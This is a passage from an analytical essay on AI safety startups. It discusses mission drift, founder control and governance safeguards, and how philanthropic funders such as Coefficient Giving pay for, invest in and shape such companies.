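But to keep this influence, Anthropic has to keep up with the other labs. Each better model it releases gives OpenAI and Google a reason to hurry, and the revenue pays for Anthropic's next model. Engineers who worry about AI also feel comfortable joining Anthropic, so some people who would have stayed out of the race now take part in it. Anthropic has sometimes held back. It says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but chose not to release it then. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following year.

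Anthropic's net effect on safety depends largely on how quickly other labs would have moved without it, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that. If its competition brought dangerous AI forward by two weeks, a few good safety practices could easily make up for the lost time. If it was a year, Anthropic's influence would have to do more for safety than everything governments, researchers and other labs could have done with the extra time.

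Working with the most capable models was part of Anthropic's plan, so its growth isn't clearly mission drift. If the critics are right, a company can follow its original mission and still make the world more dangerous, and safeguards against drift wouldn't prevent that.

### How founders lose control

A cap table shows who owns a company's shares. Suppose two founders keep 90% and set aside 10% for staff. They then raise four rounds, each time selling a fifth of the company to new investors. If every share has one vote, the table looks like this:

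| After | Founders | Staff | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Seed round | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Series A | 57.6% | 6.4% | 36% |
| Series B | 46.1% | 5.1% | 48.8% |
| Series C | 36.9% | 4.1% | 59% |

The founders lose their majority at Series B, and the investors gain one at Series C. Control can change sooner if the founders disagree. After Series A, each founder has 28.8% of the votes, so if one wants to sell the company and the investors agree, they have 64.8% together.

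Founders can also lose control of the board while they still own most of the shares. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. After Series B, a typical board might have two founders, two investors and one independent director, who casts the deciding vote when the founders and investors disagree. Investors usually also negotiate a veto over some decisions, such as issuing new shares or selling the company.

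An investor can influence a company that is short of money without owning a majority of it. Suppose the startup with the checking system has six months of cash left, and its only willing investor thinks the system is a distraction. The founders could own 70% of the shares and still have to choose between dropping the system and closing the company.

### What the safeguards can enforce

One commenter on AE Studio's essay recommended public benefit corporation status, a legal form that lets directors turn down a profitable plan because it conflicts with the company's public purpose, but does much less to make them turn it down. In Delaware, where many American startups register, only shareholders can sue over a failure to weigh that purpose, and in a private company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. Directors who consider the purpose honestly and then choose profit are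 usually not liable, and shareholders can vote to give up the status.

People often confuse this legal form with a "B Corp" certificate, which is a voluntary label from a private organisation. The same commenter doubted that the founders of a young company should spend time getting one.

**Founder voting control.** Founders can keep control by giving their own shares extra votes. With ten votes per share, the founders in the cap table would still have 85% of the votes after Series C. They could then appoint the board and refuse an offer to buy the company, unless an investor had negotiated a veto. But extra votes don't bring in money, and they protect the mission only from other people, since nobody can outvote the founders if they drift from it themselves.

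Apollo has reserved two board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission above other considerations. The first, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, holds one of the board's three current seats. Mission directors are due to have two of six seats when the board expands. Unless Apollo gives them a veto, the other directors could outvote them two to one now and four to two later. Mission directors can still find out what the company is doing and object early. Apollo says it is working on further safeguards.

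Anthropic gives more power to outsiders through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. This lets the trustees replace directors who ignore the mission. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI shows how investors can put pressure on a company's governance structure. Its nonprofit originally controlled the business directly. *The OpenAI Governance Transition* explains that part of SoftBank's $40 billion investment in April 2025 depended on OpenAI changing its structure. In 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, Rob Wiblin objected that under the plan OpenAI announced that May, the nonprofit would lose its power to give the company orders and become one shareholder among several.

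OpenAI became a public benefit corporation that October, but only after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had won concessions. The nonprofit kept significant control, and the mission takes priority over profit on safety and security issues. The attorneys general had power over OpenAI because it had started as a charity, and they would have had much less over a startup that began as an ordinary company.

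Founders who can pick their investors may avoid some fights, as Apollo seems to have done. This protection weakens as the company grows and needs more money than those investors have. The whole $25 million Juniper was seeking for its second fund would have bought only about 2% of Goodfire in its Series B. Early investors may also sell their shares to people with different priorities.

A contract can protect an evaluator's right to publish. Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't object just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. However, the right to publish doesn't make up for evidence Apollo never sees.

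A company's promises about its own conduct are harder to enforce. McGrath's promises about Goodfire are public, so people can hold him to them, but they aren't a contract with anyone. Employees are often the first to notice when a company breaks such a promise, so critics objected that Goodfire had asked staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that some of these agreements were secret. McGrath replied that Goodfire no longer included them in its standard paperwork.

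**Shared equity pools.** AE Studio proposed that safety startups each own a small part of the others. If 50 companies each put 1% of their shares into a common pool and one of them became worth $5 billion, its contribution would be worth $50 million, or $1 million for each company. Founders who stood to gain from the others' success might find it easier to close a failing company than to turn it into something harmful.

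If the most successful company were worth only $100 million, each company's share would be $20,000, too little to change anyone's mind. The pool also can't stop a founder from drifting from the safety mission. It might make the other founders less willing to object, since they would profit if the drifting company did well.

None of these safeguards binds people who leave. When several Epoch AI employees left to start Mechanize, some people in the effective altruism movement objected. One accused a founder of speeding up AI with research that donors had funded for AI safety. The founder replied that the company had used none of the donors' money, and that it would be absurd to expect former employees to follow past funders' views forever.

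### Do safety companies always go wrong?

A commenter on Landes and Mawby's essay wrote that AI safety companies "almost inevitably devolve into making things worse". Someone defending the essay replied that there are too few known examples to establish a pattern. They accepted Anthropic as the strongest example but didn't think a handful of cases should count against every safety company. Landes and Mawby also point out that nonprofits can drift, for example towards whatever pleases grantmakers or gets papers into prestigious conferences.

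The five companies above cast doubt on "almost inevitably". Apollo is still studying the problem it started with and has publicly criticised the most powerful company it works with. Conjecture changed its research plan without becoming less worried about AI. Goodfire is harder to classify because people disagree about whether its newest work makes AI safer.

These companies can't show how common drift is. They are well known and had different outcomes, and a startup that quietly changed its product in its second year would be much harder to find. Even a random sample of five would be too small to estimate the rate well. If 30% of safety companies eventually abandoned their missions, there would still be a 17% chance that none of the five had.

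Most of these companies are also young. Apollo has been a company for less than a year and has announced only a seed round. If it grows as it hopes to, it will probably need much larger investors and may not be able to choose them as carefully.

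## Philanthropic money for safety companies

Philanthropic money could help a safety company resist drift. In the earlier example, a foundation that valued the checking system could have paid for it, giving the founders less reason to build what their other customers wanted. Foundations have much more money for AI safety in 2026 than in 2025, but many have little experience paying companies.

### How a charity can pay a company

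Suppose a startup wants to build a tool that lets an outside auditor check whether a lab has changed a model since its last safety test. Development will cost $2 million and has a 25% chance of success. A foundation that wants the tool to exist could pay for it in several ways:

| Arrangement | Who loses money if the tool fails | Who profits if it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Grant of $2m | The foundation | The company's shareholders |
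| Contract for services | The foundation up to the agreed fee, the company beyond it | The company's shareholders |
| Purchase of shares for $2m | The foundation, as a shareholder | All shareholders, including the foundation |
| Prize for a working tool | The company and its investors | The company's shareholders, who also benefit from the prize |
| Promise to buy the finished tool | The company and its investors | The company's shareholders |

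A grant is the simplest arrangement, but private shareholders may profit from it. A careful foundation therefore defines what the public will get, such as free access for regulators. The Gates Foundation's *Kainomyx, Inc* (2026) records a typical grant of this kind, which gave a Californian company $652,740 for 11 months' work on a malaria drug for low- and middle-income countries.

Coefficient Giving bought shares in the same company. Longterm Wiki's *Kainomyx — Antimalarial Drug (2025)* lists an investment of $899,999, made under Coefficient's old name, Open Philanthropy, and following an earlier investment in 2021. If the drug succeeds, Coefficient, unlike the Gates Foundation, could get money back to spend on something else.

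A contract for services suits a startup that already has something to sell. A foundation might hire the startup to audit five models for a fixed fee. If the audits take twice as long as planned, the startup pays for the extra time.

With a prize, the foundation pays only for success. The startup's investors would risk $2 million on a 25% chance of winning, so they would need a prize of at least $8 million to break even. A prize that size would cost the foundation $2 million on average, the same as the grant, but investors normally want a profit for taking the risk, so the prize would have to be bigger. If a rival enters and cuts the startup's chance of winning, it would have to be bigger still.

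The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which AI labs help check each other's security under independent supervision. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the fund will also consider grants for planned inspections. These grants would help groups that can't afford to do the work before receiving a prize.

A purchase promise resembles a prize, except that the company has to supply the product as well as invent it. A foundation might agree to buy 50 licences for regulators and nonprofits, at $200,000 each, if the tool passes a specified test. The founders could then show investors $10 million of likely sales. But a startup that finds a better way to solve the problem might fail a test written in advance.

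American foundations can also make loans or buy shares for a charitable purpose through what the law calls program-related investments. Anderson and Brown (2026) note in *A grant isn't always the right tool* that only a small fraction of foundations do so. According to an essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, funders who are generous and willing to take risks with grants become "risk-averse nitpickers" when the recipient is a company.

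AI safety funders have had similar trouble. The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing managers said it closed partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. Some newer programmes are more flexible. BlueDot Impact can give seed grants to companies in some cases. Mercor, which sells AI training data, has a $5 million safety fund open to small startups that don't sell such data themselves.

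### Why Coefficient gives its shares to a malaria charity

Coefficient plans to invest in several AI and biosecurity companies over the next few years, though grants will remain its main way of giving. In October 2026 it announced that by default the shares would go to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for bed nets, and not to Coefficient or Good Ventures. Good Ventures is the foundation of Coefficient's main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

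Coefficient committed future equity from its AI investments to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) because it also funds work on AI policy, which it wants to keep "credibly independent", according to AMF's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Suppose Coefficient owned 10% of an auditing startup worth $50 million and paid for a campaign to make audits compulsory. If the new law raised the startup's value to $200 million, Coefficient's stake would go from $5 million to $20 million, and opponents could say it had campaigned for its own profit. If AMF owned the shares, Coefficient wouldn't receive the $15 million gain.

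Coefficient Giving may still benefit indirectly. It provided $212 million of a $276 million grant to AMF in August, its largest grant ever (Coefficient Giving, 2026). If AMF later sold the shares for $20 million, Coefficient could give it $20 million less and spend the difference elsewhere. This incentive seems weak for now, because Coefficient and Good Ventures have promised another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028 to programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, including $2 billion for malaria (Reid, 2026). But the incentive would grow with the investments, which Coefficient expects to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

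The policy also leaves Coefficient's reputation at stake. Staff who chose a company will want it to succeed, and may be slow to fund a rival or a researcher who thinks its product is useless. Personal conflicts need separate rules, and Coefficient Giving tells staff to refuse gifts from grantees where they can, disclose any gift they accept worth more than $50, and get approval before taking outside payments.

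The source of the philanthropic money creates a much larger conflict of interest. The Next Web points out that the money comes from the same handful of AI companies, whether through founders, employees or company budgets. A funder can give away its shares in a small auditing firm and still depend on donors who would lose billions if strict regulation hurt the labs.

Giving the shares away may also put the company's safety work at risk. If the voting rights go with the shares, a malaria charity will have a say in the company's future. AMF's trustees have a duty to fight malaria, so they would have good reason to accept the highest offer for the company, even from a buyer who planned to drop its safety work. Coefficient could reduce this risk by getting protections for the safety mission written into the company's rules before giving the shares away.

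### Project Tailwind

Coefficient has usually found its grantees through its own research. In September 2026 it began asking for founders directly. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a call for "ambitious AI safety initiatives", and it tells readers that there are critical problems "that no one owns". Coefficient publishes a list of initiatives it wants to fund and has divided the money into three tiers, named after stages of venture funding:

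| Tier | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million |
| Scale | $20 million to more than $200 million |

The smallest award would be twice what the incubator Surplus invests in a company, and the top tier could cover everything Goodfire has raised from investors. Founders can apply at any time. Coefficient automatically rejects proposals that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be written by AI.

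The first of those filters is stricter than any that most venture funds apply. A company selling ordinary security for business agents would probably fail it, even if its sales were growing fast. A method of verifying an AI treaty would pass, although it has no customers now.

The call is for organisations and initiatives, which could include companies as well as nonprofits. Since Coefficient also plans to invest in companies, a founder whose organisation could be either would be wise to ask Coefficient before registering. A nonprofit can't sell shares, and turning it into a company takes time and legal work, as it did for Apollo Research.

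### How much money there is

The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists how much 13 funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The figures add up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 total, but several are rough or cover more than AI:

| Funder | Expected in 2026 | What to know about the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1bn | Covers catastrophic risks in general |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250m | An estimate; no list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November |
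| Longview Philanthropy | $200m | An earlier target, mostly for other donors' money |
| Macroscopic | $100m | An upper limit that includes animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | $100m | A target; it had raised more than $60m by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64m | Mostly money from Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | $45m | First round only; Tallinn and Moskovitz are among its funders |
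| Six smaller funders | $93m | Some of it passes through other funders in the list |

The true total for AI safety is therefore probably lower, though Coefficient's share alone would make 2026 a record year. Most of the money pays for research, training and policy work at nonprofits.

Coefficient's planned investments may matter more to companies than the total. If they came to $300 million by the end of 2027, they would be comparable to the $439 million that New Market Pitch counted in AI safety funding rounds in the first five months of 2026. Some will go to biosecurity, but Coefficient could still become one of the largest investors in AI safety. The dedicated venture funds have far less to invest.

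### Is there a $100 billion market?

Surplus tells founders this is an excellent time to start a company, because charities can buy services from companies and invest in them. It predicts vast sums from Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation, and says there is a $100 billion market that no one has built yet.

If Surplus means $100 billion a year, the figure is far too high. That would be 54 times the total in the table above, including the grants that pay nonprofits' salaries.

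Philanthropic money is growing. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026), Olson expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Reuters' *Factbox-Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said it will put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders also say they will give away 80% of their equity.

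Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the two listings will produce $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. That would provide $18.5 billion a year if the owners gave away 5% annually, roughly the legal minimum for an American private foundation, or $37 billion a year if they spent everything within ten years. The money has to cover every cause its owners care about. Coefficient is giving as much to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 as it has allocated to all catastrophic risks.

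If a quarter of the $18.5 billion goes to AI safety and a fifth of that goes to companies, the market would be about $900 million a year. That is less than 1% of Surplus's figure but about a third of what Gartner expects all organisations to spend on software for securing AI in 2026. It could support a good number of companies.

Surplus's figure is more plausible as a total over many years and for all causes, which would make it 27% of the $370 billion. Charities already buy a lot from companies, including bed nets, drugs and computing. But an AI safety startup can't sell a tool for detecting deceptive AI to a malaria programme, so most of that market would be of no use to it.

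Even $900 million would arrive unevenly. Founders and employees usually can't sell their shares immediately after a listing, and the value of a pledge changes with the share price.

### Using shares to reward public benefit

Manifund originally aimed to build "impact markets", in which an investor funds a charitable project early on and a later funder who thinks the project did good pays for the result. The investor keeps some of that payment as a reward for spotting the project first.

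Manifund tried impact markets with small forecasting projects, but then had little to do for six months while it waited for results. Its founder, Austin Chen, concluded that small trials weren't worth the complication. When he proposed a session on impact markets at a recent conference, nobody signed up, although the speakers included Paul Christiano, who had helped come up with the idea.

Chen still thinks such markets are the best way to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale. But he now argues that founders can get much of the benefit by starting an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation. The law already settles who owns a company's shares and how staff can earn them, so nobody has to invent an accounting system for nonprofits. Small funders can buy shares early, and larger ones can later award the company a prize, buy its product or invest at a higher price.

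Suppose a small fund pays $100,000 for 10% of a startup that builds a free tool that detects whether someone has tampered with a model. Two years later, auditors everywhere use the tool, but nobody pays for it. A large foundation decides the work was worth $5 million to the public and buys the small fund's shares at that valuation, for $500,000. The small fund has made $400,000, enough to back four more startups.

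If one bet in five works out like this, the small fund breaks even. The foundation doesn't have to predict which of the five will succeed, and the founders still own most of a company now valued at $5 million.

The foundation could instead give the company a $5 million prize, but then the early backer wouldn't automatically get anything. The company might owe tax on the prize, and its board might prefer to spend the rest on hiring. The small fund's shares would probably be worth more, but the fund would still need a buyer.

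Early backers also have to believe that a later funder will pay. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on making AI accept correction, has paid about $75,000 in prizes for existing work so far in 2026. That helps researchers but is far too little to attract investors. A public commitment from a funder the size of Coefficient would help much more, if the funder explained how it would value the work.

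Paying for good results can also encourage reckless projects. Suppose a tool has an even chance of doing $5 million of good or $10 million of harm, perhaps because attackers can use it too. On average, it does $2.5 million of harm. But the small fund would get $500,000 in the good case and lose only its $100,000 in the bad one, so it would still expect a profit. To avoid this, the later funder would have to judge projects by the harm they could have done as well as by what happened, and say so beforehand.

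Ordinary shares also bring back the problem of mission drift. If a security company offers $50 million for the startup and plans to charge for the tool, the startup's shareholders will prefer that offer to the foundation's $5 million valuation. An impact market for nonprofits would not have given them that choice.

### When foundations are the only customers

Suppose a startup sells its evaluation software to ten safety nonprofits for $200,000 a year each, and seven of them rely on Coefficient for most of their income. The startup has ten customers, but $1.4 million of its $2 million revenue depends on one funder. If Coefficient decides another line of research is more promising, the startup could lose those seven contracts within a year.

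This is a realistic worry because the money comes from so few people. Coefficient provides more than half of the bulletin's total for 2026. Coefficient's main funder, Moskovitz, is also providing $29 million, almost half, of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and Tallinn is providing the rest.

Philanthropic demand is also hard to predict. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in that round but recommended $63 million. One track that was supposed to distribute $2 million to $4 million came to $31 million. A startup selling to the fund's grantees could have seen its sales rise sharply without improving its product.

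Funders also care about things that most customers ignore. The Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew one recommendation in October because it objected to the recipient's public statements. The fund may have been right, but a company with a hundred business customers wouldn't usually lose its income over its public statements.

Revenue from foundations is also weaker evidence of wider demand than revenue from businesses. A bank that spends $200,000 of its own money on a monitoring tool presumably expects the tool to save it more than that. A nonprofit may buy the same tool because its grant has a budget for software. If investors value the startup at ten times its revenue, seven $200,000 contracts with nonprofits add $14 million to its valuation, but they provide little evidence that other kinds of customers would buy the tool.

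Coefficient would have another conflict of interest if it had invested in the startup, because its grants to the nonprofits would raise the startup's sales and therefore the value of the shares it had given to AMF. It could avoid this by letting the nonprofits choose their own tools and asking startups to report separately how much they sell to its grantees.

Foundation revenue can be better evidence of public benefit than commercial revenue, because a foundation can pay to protect people other than the customer. The quality of that evidence depends on the foundation's judgment, and a startup with one dominant funder has nobody else to tell it when that judgment is wrong.

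### The grant to Resolution

Large grants to nonprofits can also make it harder for companies to recruit. In July 2026 Coefficient announced a $160 million grant to Resolution, an AI safety nonprofit that merged with the research group Timaeus. The grant is larger than Goodfire's Series B and more than six times the size of the second fund Juniper was trying to raise. Redwood Research is getting more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years.

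Spread over four years, $160 million is $40 million a year, enough for 100 people at $400,000 each, including computing and other costs. If one of those people earned $300,000 a year and instead started a company that paid her $120,000, she would give up $720,000 over four years. With a 10% chance of success and a fifth of the shares at the end, she would need a successful company to sell for $36 million to break even on average.

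That is less than half the $76 million she needed when the alternative was a job at an AI lab. But some people who worry about AI don't want to work for a lab, so the lab's higher salary may not tempt them. They don't have that objection to a well-funded nonprofit, which also pays well and doesn't have to find customers.

The same applies to people choosing what kind of organisation to found. A nonprofit that receives $20 million through Project Tailwind gives up no ownership and doesn't have to promise investors an exit. But its founder can't get rich by selling it, and it will probably have to ask Coefficient for more money when the grant runs out.

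No founder seems to have said publicly that the Resolution grant led them to close or abandon a company. Apollo Research and Luthien both went from nonprofit to company. If the work at Resolution has no possible customers, a talented founder makes a good choice by going there instead of starting an unsuitable company.

Resolution could help startups by buying from them. Spending 5% of its grant on their products would bring them $8 million, as much as 40 nonprofits each paying $200,000 for a one-year contract. But a nonprofit with that much money can also hire engineers to build its own tools, and it would have good reason to if its supplier might not survive the year.

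Funders can reduce the incentive to start a nonprofit by offering companies similar amounts on terms that suit them. In October 2026, BlueDot and Entrepreneurs First announced Fulcrum, a programme whose participants may receive either a grant or an investment. If Coefficient offers the same choice with much larger sums, founders won't have to choose a nonprofit just because more funding is available that way.
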